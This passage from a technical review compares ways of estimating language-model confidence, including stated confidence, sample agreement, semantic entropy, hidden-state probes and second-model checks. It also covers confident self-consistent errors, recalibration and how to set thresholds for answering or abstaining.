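| Accuracy | 31% | 54% | 27% | 8% |
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Exact match rate | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, count-only | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Best combination | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Agreement did far better than stated confidence on every model. Even the exact match rate, which counts identical answers, had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.22 higher than stated confidence. The six-level scale produces many ties, which lower the AUROC of stated confidence, but probably not by much, since finer scales brought only a small gain in the tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues.

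Stated confidence was also worse calibrated than the exact match rate on SimpleQA. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.54 versus 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.38 versus 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.49 versus 0.13 for GPT-4o.

Mean token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over candidate tokens, averaged over one answer. For GPT-4o, it performed as well as semantic entropy computed from ten extra samples, with practically no extra computation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both mean token entropy and sequence probability were barely better than guessing. Developers therefore have to test token-based scores on the model they are using before relying on them.

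### Combining the signals

Chauhan and colleagues trained classifiers that combined these scores, including logistic regression, random forests and a weighted average. For each dataset, they trained the classifiers on a random 70% of the graded answers, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with 25 random splits.

The best classifier had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets covered factual questions, mathematics, reading comprehension, code and longer texts. This comparison favours the single scores, because the study used the test answers to pick the best one, which a developer could not do.

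On SimpleQA, the improvement was small. AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0.845 to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.838 to 0.874 for GPT-4o, but did not rise for GPT-4o-mini. Many of the scores measure the same disagreement in slightly different ways, so each adds little to the others.

Calibration improved much more. Logistic regression reduced the ECE on SimpleQA to 0.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The weighted average ranked answers about as well, but its ECE was between 0.31 and 0.42. Its weights were chosen to maximise AUROC, which doesn't measure whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right.

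These gains require graded answers, but logistic regression and the weighted average often levelled off after 100 to 200 of them. Classifiers trained on one dataset also worked on a related one, with an AUROC at most 0.03 lower than that of classifiers trained on the target dataset. The published transfer results measure ranking, however, and calibration may transfer less well. A classifier trained on HotpotQA would probably be far too confident on SimpleQA, because the four models answered 89 to 94% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 8 to 54% of the SimpleQA questions.

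### Different ways of asking give different rankings

Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways. The first was a number from 0 to 100, and the second was one of five labels, from certain to no idea. In the third, the model either answered or passed, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing.

If all three formats measured the same confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The study's preregistered test required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between every pair of formats. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

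| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The models also passed on questions when their stated confidence implied they should answer. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p is above 2/3. At 90% confidence, the average is 0.7 points, so the model should never pass. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those.

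The numbers fall in such a narrow range that there is little variation to correlate, which partly explains the low figures. The narrow range also makes it harder to use the numbers to find errors.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* found most confidence methods robust to changes in the prompt, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. It defines robustness as one minus the average standard deviation of the score across prompts. Suppose three prompts give one question scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95, and another question 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90. Both standard deviations are about 0.02, so robustness is about 0.98, yet the two questions swap order with every change of prompt. A model that nearly always states a high number can therefore be robust by this measure and still rank questions unreliably.

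When questions vary widely in difficulty, a confidence score can get a high AUROC entirely by separating hard questions from easy ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated questions whose chance of a right answer ranged evenly from 0 to 1. A score that gave each question's true chance but ignored the answer itself had an AUROC of 0.83. Semantic entropy also benefits from this effect, since it is the same for every answer to a question.

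### Separating calibration from the ability to sort answers

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence, sample agreement and their probe for disagreement on the same 842 questions. They measured agreement across ten samples drawn at a temperature of 0.8. To distinguish calibration from usefulness, they split the Brier score into three parts, a method the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973.

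The method puts answers with similar scores into groups. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all the answers, cₖ its average score and aₖ its accuracy, and let a be the accuracy over all the answers. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ wₖ(cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ wₖ(aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability is a squared version of the gap that ECE measures, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the groups differ more in accuracy, which means the score separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so it is the same for every score on the same answers.

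The 100 answers used earlier to illustrate ECE can serve as an example. Sixty had a score of 0.9 and were right 75% of the time, and 40 had a score of 0.5 and were right 45% of the time. Overall accuracy was 63%. The three parts are

- reliability = 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145
- resolution = 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216
- uncertainty = 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.2331

The Brier score is therefore 0.0145 − 0.0216 + 0.2331 = 0.2260. If every answer had received a score of 0.63, reliability and resolution would both be zero and the Brier score would be 0.2331.

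These are the results for the 842 questions, with ECE calculated over 15 groups and the reliability and resolution over ten.

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0366 | 0.00171 | 0.03160 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0500 | 0.00219 | 0.05154 | 0.1524 |
| Sample agreement | 0.0704 | 0.00808 | 0.06371 | 0.1465 |

The models answered 28.15% of the questions correctly, so the uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. Adding the parts gives 0.1724 for stated confidence, 0.1529 for the probe and 0.1466 for agreement, all within about 0.001 of the published Brier scores. They differ slightly because the formula is exact only when all the scores in a group are equal.

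Agreement had the worst ECE of the three signals but twice the resolution of stated confidence. Compared with stated confidence, its poorer reliability raised its Brier score by 0.006, while its better resolution lowered it by 0.032. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor stated confidence, the least informative signal.

Stated confidence also has a low ECE partly because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated it. They converted the five labels to probabilities, then recalibrated these separately for each combination of model and task. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.5. A user who reads the model's own words gets no such correction. The recalibration probably explains why stated confidence looks well calibrated here but badly calibrated in the SimpleQA results.

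Because the comparison pools the combinations, any score recalibrated for each task can gain some resolution just from differences in difficulty between tasks. If all three signals gain the same amount this way, agreement's advantage within a single task may be more than twofold.

All five models in the study come from one family and have at most 7 billion parameters. The full design included mathematics as well as factual recall, and only 10 of its 30 combinations of model and task had all three signals. The results are therefore good evidence that ECE can mislead, but weaker evidence about the size of the gap between agreement and stated confidence on factual questions.

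### Other languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared calibration in English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions per language and four signals: the probability of the chosen option, how often the model chose it in repeated samples, a confidence level the model stated as a number, and a hedge such as "probably".

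Native speakers rated how confident each hedge made the model sound, which gave each hedge a numerical score. Italian and Hindi speakers read expressions of low certainty as more confident than most others did, while Japanese speakers read expressions of high certainty as less confident. A fixed conversion from English hedges to probabilities would therefore misrepresent how people read equivalent hedges in another language.

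Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and stated numbers. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Instruction tuning made token probabilities and repeated sampling better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it worsened their calibration. It improved the calibration of stated confidence.

As in the SimpleQA results, agreement between repeated answers ranks above the model's stated confidence. However, wrong guesses match much more often when the model chooses among four options than when it recalls a name. The ranking is also based on calibration, which a developer with graded answers can often correct.

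### What each score costs

Stated confidence takes little computation, so agreement should be judged by whether it justifies the extra computation it needs. Li and colleagues measured the tokens and time used with Llama-3.2-3B on multiple-choice science questions, conversational questions, mathematics and code. The token counts in the table are per example and exclude the original answer. The times are for up to 100 examples.

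| Score | Extra replies | Extra tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 1 | 68.3 | 173.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 | 224.3 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224.3 | 443.8 |

Generating the samples took up nearly all of the sampling methods' running time. A method that compares the samples only by shared words took 435.3 seconds, so the entailment model added only 6 to 9 seconds. The full results list 5.1 seconds for a method called SAR, which looks wrong because SAR needs the same five samples. That figure probably leaves out the sampling time.

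The difference in token use should be smaller for factual recall because the answers are short. Five samples of ten tokens each add only 50 tokens. Stating confidence can take more tokens than sampling if the model reasons before stating its confidence but not before each sample, as in Podolak and Verma's test.

If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens before every answer, sampling ten more answers adds at least 10,000 tokens, while stating a confidence percentage at the end of the original answer adds only a few.

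For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, token entropy gives an AUROC of 0.84 without any extra samples. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated confidence gives an AUROC of 0.59, while semantic entropy gives 0.83 but requires ten extra samples. Customers of most closed models are closer to the second case, because they often can't access token probabilities.

### The largest closed models

The evidence on large models is mixed. For Llama-3.3-70B on TriviaQA, stated confidence did better than agreement, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, agreement did much better. Model size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The SimpleQA test had harder questions, twice as many samples and a coarser confidence scale, and any of these could have favoured agreement.

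The closed models in these comparisons, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are well behind the current ones. Newer models may state their confidence better, as the spread of results on ConfidenceBench suggests. Their samples may also agree with each other more or less often than those of older models, particularly where the provider fixes the temperature.

Li and colleagues asked for confidence as a number alone, and Chauhan and colleagues asked for a level on a short scale. The most relevant test for a current closed model would use hard factual questions and let the model reason before stating a precise probability. It would then compare that probability with the agreement among several newly sampled answers and report how many tokens each method used.

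## Wrong answers that confidence scores miss

An AUROC averaged over all wrong answers can hide a group of errors that the confidence score almost never detects. Most confidence scores detect an error only when the model spreads its probability over several answers, so they miss errors where the model puts nearly all its probability on one wrong answer.

One cause is a common misconception. If enough of the training text says that people use only 10% of their brains, the model will probably say so too. Another is a strong but false association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This can lead a model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu".

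A model can also confuse similar people or things. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, mention the false claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, a novel by another British spy writer, John le Carré. A model can also give consistent answers about a subject it has no information on. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, suggests that models asked about obscure people sometimes repeatedly give the most common answer to that kind of question, such as "politician" for an occupation.

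### Sorting errors by agreement and confidence

Chauhan sorts hallucinations into four types, abbreviated DECK, by whether the model's sampled answers agree and whether the model gives its answer a high probability. Confidence here means a score based on token probabilities, including P(True), not the confidence a model states in words.

| Type | Samples agree | Token confidence | Signals that can catch it | Llama-3-8B's errors |
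|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Agreement | 23 |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | Neither | 35 |
| Confabulation | No | Low | Both | 119 |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token confidence | 28 |

The fourth column follows from the definitions, since a score that measures agreement can't flag an answer on which the samples agree. The number of errors of each type has to be measured. The counts in the last column follow from Chauhan's figures for 500 TriviaQA questions, of which Llama-3-8B got 205 wrong. An agreement score flagged 142 of these errors and P(True) flagged 147, but neither score flagged 35 of them (17%). Flagging an answer whenever either score was low would have caught the other 170 errors, but would also have flagged 93 of the 295 right answers.

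These counts depend on the thresholds. For each score, Chauhan chose the threshold that maximised the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged. A stricter threshold would move some Entrenched errors into other types.

Chauhan also tested whether particular kinds of question produce the expected types. On PopQA questions about popular subjects, 53 to 87% of the answers from three models fell into the Entrenched group, as predicted. But this test counted right answers as well as wrong ones, and right answers usually have high agreement and high confidence too, so it doesn't show that errors about popular subjects are mostly Entrenched.

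Questions that no one can answer gave the worst results. On 500 of them, 13 of 15 confidence scores had an AUROC below 0.5 for GPT-4o, and the AUROC for P(True) was 0.33. But a response counted as right only if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know", so the test measured whether abstentions got higher scores than attempted answers. Excluding abstentions, as many studies do, would leave no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

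### Errors repeated in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They took the model's most probable answer to each question and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the first answer.

This definition also depends on the temperature. An answer needs a probability of about 95.5% per sample to have an even chance of appearing 15 times in a row. If the model is choosing between two single-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises a probability of 82% to that level. Some of these errors would therefore vary at a temperature of 1.

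Tan and colleagues counted the errors of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors, which may be one reason sample agreement did worse than stated confidence on Llama-3.3-70B.

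Faulty reference answers could explain part of this pattern, because a correct answer that is marked wrong also tends to recur in every sample. Larger models would not make such cases less common.

Tan and colleagues built two sets of questions to test detectors. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all inconsistent errors in the other. Both sets had the same number of right and wrong answers. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA.

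| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC drops largely because of how the errors were selected. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with a wrong one. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.44 would mean that about 88% of the right answers had zero entropy. Some results for other models were slightly above 0.5, probably because the entropy came from a separate set of ten samples. The same selection inflates the 0.91 by removing the errors that semantic entropy is worst at detecting.

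The other drops are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those scores to select the errors. P(True) fell by 0.09 to 0.15 across four models and two question sets. Both P(True) and the probes still separated many self-consistent errors from right answers. But the probes were trained on examples whose only errors were self-consistent ones, so a probe trained on a normal mixture of errors might do worse.

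Tan and colleagues did not test stated confidence. It could in principle help with these errors, because a model can repeat a wrong answer while stating low confidence in it. But P(True), which is also the model's own judgement of its answer, performed worse on these errors, which suggests that stated confidence would too.

### Hidden states and false associations

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. Earlier research found that during recall, the early layers add information about the subject to its hidden states, the middle layers pass it to the last token, and the upper layers pick out the answer. If a false association goes through the same stages, the hidden states should look much like those for a right answer.

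They tested this on the pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, without instruction tuning. The models completed 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they stopped the model from using the tokens of the person's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the wrong answer depended strongly on the name.

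Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows how well several scores separated each kind of error from right answers.

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Sample agreement | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |

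Training the model to refuse also worked less well for associated errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 right answers, it refused 82% of new questions of the unassociated kind. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions of the associated kind.

Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors about the least popular people and 29% of those about the most popular. Models make fewer errors overall about popular people, but those errors are therefore harder to detect.

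As with self-consistent errors, the way the errors were selected probably explains part of the result. Hiding the name can change a model's probabilities more when most of the probability was on one answer than when it was already spread out. The method is therefore likely to select confident errors, which token probability would miss almost by definition.

The probe's AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates false associations from facts. Tan and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors with probes trained and tested on the same question set. The evidence supports the claim that hidden states reflect recall more than truth, though they still contain some information about truth.

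### Confident errors after post-training

Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant through stages such as instruction tuning. Huang and colleagues tested whether post-training adds confident errors by comparing five pretrained models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families with their instruction-tuned versions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and answered 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The researchers counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its length-normalised probability was at least 0.95.

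The pretrained models made 38 to 104 confident errors each, and the instruction-tuned versions made 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. Two annotators checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493. However, one published table lists 1,768 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B and another lists 924, and the tables also disagree on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. Each version of the comparison still shows at least a tenfold increase in confident errors.

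Confident right answers also became more common, rising from 1,885 to 5,140 for Qwen3-8B, so the increase in errors alone overstates the damage. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, the share that were right fell from 97% to 74%. A user who trusted all of these answers would see errors rise from about 1 in 39 to 1 in 4.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but their figures don't support this for every model. Removing the chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Without the template, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the pretrained models, so the weights clearly matter too.

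They also tested Tülu 3, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained model to 258 after training on example responses, 621 after training on which of two responses people or other models preferred, and 852 after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program could check.

Many of these errors were also stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 for each confident error, the instruction-tuned models repeated the same wrong answer all ten times for 68.4% of the errors. For Mistral-7B, this share fell to 44.1% at a temperature of 1, but the models rarely switched to the right answer.

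The study reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 in pretrained models and 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones, though the 0.51 probably applies only to confident answers. When Gabriel and Wang tested instruction-tuned models on the same two question sets, sample agreement had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 over all answers.

Other signals were better than sample agreement at separating wrong from right answers when the model was confident. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for sample agreement. Probes on the hidden states of several versions of Mistral-7B had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. This fits other evidence that hidden states contain some information about these errors that repeated sampling misses.

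Standard preference training keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Huang and colleagues propose limiting that reward. With Mistral-7B, the limit led to 35% fewer confident errors than standard training after eight passes through the data, but only 2% fewer after one. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the harm of repeated training, since the limited version still made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, compared with 1,615 before this training began.

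### Reasoning and repeated errors

Models that reason before answering may repeat their errors more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. This avoids comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, which would be unreliable because the two usually differ in training as well.

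Each model answered every problem eight times at a temperature of 0.6. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, were identical. If there are n wrong answers and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this is

chance of a match = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose six of the eight answers are wrong, of which four are identical and the other two are unique. The chance of a match is 4 × 3 / (6 × 5), or 0.4.

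Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons, which covered two models and five sets of problems. On MATH-500, which contains competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains hard science questions with four options, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model.

Reasoning also makes models more accurate, so the problems they still get wrong may differ from those they get wrong without it. To account for this, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems that each model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. The chance of a match was higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

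Reasoning does not necessarily increase the total number of repeated errors. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Because there were fewer errors to repeat, the net effect on sample agreement was small. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of sample agreement fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other sets.

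All the tasks were mathematics or multiple choice, so it is untested whether reasoning has this effect on factual recall. In these tasks, a model can repeat the same wrong answer because it uses the same mistaken method each time or has few wrong options to choose from. A forgotten name has many plausible substitutes, and reasoning about it may bring up several of them. But a strong false association could easily appear in every chain of reasoning.

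### Checking with a second model

If two models make different errors, one can help check the other. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and the Llama model is much larger and probably answered many of the questions correctly.

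They used this difference to build a cross-model probe. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on graded examples reads its hidden states. A weight λ, chosen on separate data, combines this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

The second model doesn't generate text, so the check takes much less compute than drawing more samples. With Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA rose from 0.85 to 0.93. When the probes were trained on SciQ instead, it rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

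The next table shows how the choice of second model affected detection of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The second model's size mattered more than its family. Moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to one with at least 70 billion raised the combined AUROC by over 0.03, while choosing Llama over Qwen at a similar size raised it by about 0.01. With the large models, nearly all of the gain came from the second model's probe alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the first model's probe contributed nothing. The method could therefore probably check a closed model's answers, as long as the second model's hidden states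 are available.

Someone without access to hidden states can ask a second model to judge the answer. Chauhan found that this worked well when the judge was much stronger than the model it checked. On Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA, GPT-4o as judge had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.667 when Llama judged itself. On GPT-4o's own answers, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an AUROC of only 0.651, slightly lower than the 0.675 from GPT-4o's P(True). These figures cover all wrong answers, so they don't show how many Entrenched errors a judge catches.

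Shared training data limits any check of this kind. Most large models are trained on much of the same web text, so a misconception that is common there can end up in both models. Chauhan notes that this is true even of judges from different companies. The 9.6% overlap is an average over many kinds of error, and it may well be higher for popular misconceptions than for confusions between two obscure people.

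Models also tend to lack many of the same facts. If a second model doesn't know the answer, its guess may differ from the first model's wrong answer, but its wrong guesses will also differ from right answers. Suppose the first model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the second gets 60 of those 80 right. Flagging every disagreement would then flag 20 right answers, the same as the number of errors the first model made.

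## Turning a score into a decision to answer, abstain or look it up

To use a confidence score as a detector, developers must choose a threshold. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and calculating it requires a score that can be read as a probability. Few raw scores can be read that way, so developers usually recalibrate them first.

### Recalibrating a score

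Recalibration uses graded answers to fit a function that converts raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling does this by applying the formula for sampling temperature to probabilities the model has already produced, using the temperature that gives the best calibration on the graded answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the best temperature for GPT-4o on four-option questions was 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too extreme.

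Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

recalibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αz + β)))

For P(True), z is the logarithm of the probability of "True" divided by the probability of "False". If α is 0.3 and β is −0.5, raw scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.38, 0.54 and 0.71.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function that best fits the graded answers, without assuming a particular curve. In the earlier AUROC example, the answers with scores of 0.3 and 0.6 were wrong and those with 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 were right. Isotonic regression maps 0.3 to 0, both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, and both 0.8 and 0.9 to 1. Five answers are far too few in practice, because the fitted function mostly reflects chance.

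None of these methods adds information about which answers are right. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order as long as α is positive, so the AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. Temperature scaling keeps the order when every question has two options, but can change it slightly when some have more. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of two options on one question, and 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 to four options on another. The second question has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of 2 that probability falls to 0.39, while the first question's stays at 0.5.

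*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling to Qwen3-14B's P(True) scores, using 500 graded TriviaQA questions. On new TriviaQA questions, the Brier score improved from 0.314 to 0.189, while the AUROC stayed at 0.779.

The fitted function can be badly wrong on other questions, because the chance that an answer with a given score is right depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose 40% of a model's right answers and 10% of its wrong ones score near 0.9. If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 240 right answers and 40 wrong ones score near 0.9, so 86% of the answers with that score are right. If it gets only 200 of 1,000 right on a harder set, 80 right answers and 80 wrong ones do, so only 50% are right.

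Terven and colleagues applied a recalibration function fitted on TriviaQA to NQ-Open. They released only answers with a recalibrated probability above 0.65, so at least 65% should have been right. On TriviaQA, 77% were graded correct, but on NQ-Open only 37% were. Strict grading explains some of the shortfall, because the grader required an exact match with a listed answer. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses from the two sets, they found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong.

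### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Calling that threshold t and solving for L gives

L = t / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, a wrong answer loses 1 and 9 points, respectively. If wrong answers lose no points, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always worthwhile.

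*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent rule in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t. An answer's expected score is its chance of being right, so with t at 0.75 a model should answer only if that chance is above 75%.

The rule can also show whether a detector is worth using. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It flags 140 wrong answers and 160 right ones. Of the 700 remaining answers, 60 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to 8.6%.

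Whether that is an improvement depends on how many points a wrong answer loses. The table shows the system's total points when it gives every answer and when it abstains on the flagged ones.

| Loss per wrong answer | Threshold t | Give every answer | Abstain when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 640 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 600 | 580 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 200 | 460 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1,000 | 100 |

Because 53% of the flagged answers are right, withholding them raises the total score only when t is above 0.53. If each error loses 1 point, using the detector slightly lowers the total score, even though it more than halves the error rate.

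The detector's flags also become less reliable as the model improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 35 of them along with 190 right answers, so 84% of its flags would be false alarms. Withholding the flagged answers would lower the error rate from 5% to 1.9%, but it would also remove a fifth of the right answers.

### Coverage and risk

Each threshold gives a different balance between answering many questions and answering them reliably. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The detector above has 70% coverage and 8.6% selective risk.

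A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. To draw one, a tester sorts the answers from the highest score to the lowest and releases them one at a time. In the five-answer example, the order is right, right, wrong, right, wrong, so risk is 0 at coverages of 20% and 40%, 33% at 60%, 25% at 80% and 40% at 100%. A better score keeps risk low up to a higher coverage, but the curves for all scores end at the same point, because risk at 100% coverage is the model's overall error rate.

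Recalibrating with Platt scaling changes where a given threshold falls on the curve, but not the curve itself, which depends only on the order of the answers. Terven and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on TriviaQA. With raw P(True), the system answered an average of 71% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong, which earned fewer points than never answering. After recalibration, it answered 20% of the questions and got 23% of those answers wrong, which earned slightly more points than never answering.

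To get a better curve, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3-14B to judge answers. They took four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, graded all 8,000, and trained the copy to predict the grade from the question and answer. They then recalibrated this selector the same way. Its mean AUROC over three training runs was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for P(True). Refitting the logistic curve for P(True) on the same 8,000 grades barely helped, so the gain came from learning to judge answers better.

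The table shows what each method released.

| Questions | Threshold | P(True), coverage | P(True), risk | Selector, coverage | Selector, risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At the higher threshold of 0.85, P(True) released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers and one of 500 NQ-Open answers. Recalibration had made its probabilities match the share of correct answers more closely, but hardly any were above the threshold, so it was almost useless to someone who needed that much reliability. The selector released a fifth of the TriviaQA answers and kept the risk below the 15% that the threshold implies.

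On NQ-Open, the selector still ranked answers better than P(True) did, but at the higher threshold its risk was more than double the implied limit. At both thresholds, abstaining on every question would have earned more points. A developer should therefore check a threshold on questions like the ones users will ask, even if the score ranks answers to those questions well.

### Conformal abstention

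Conformal abstention chooses the threshold in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. A developer picks a maximum error rate α, grades n answers, and counts how many wrong ones the system would release at each threshold. If that count is k, the lowest acceptable threshold is the one at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

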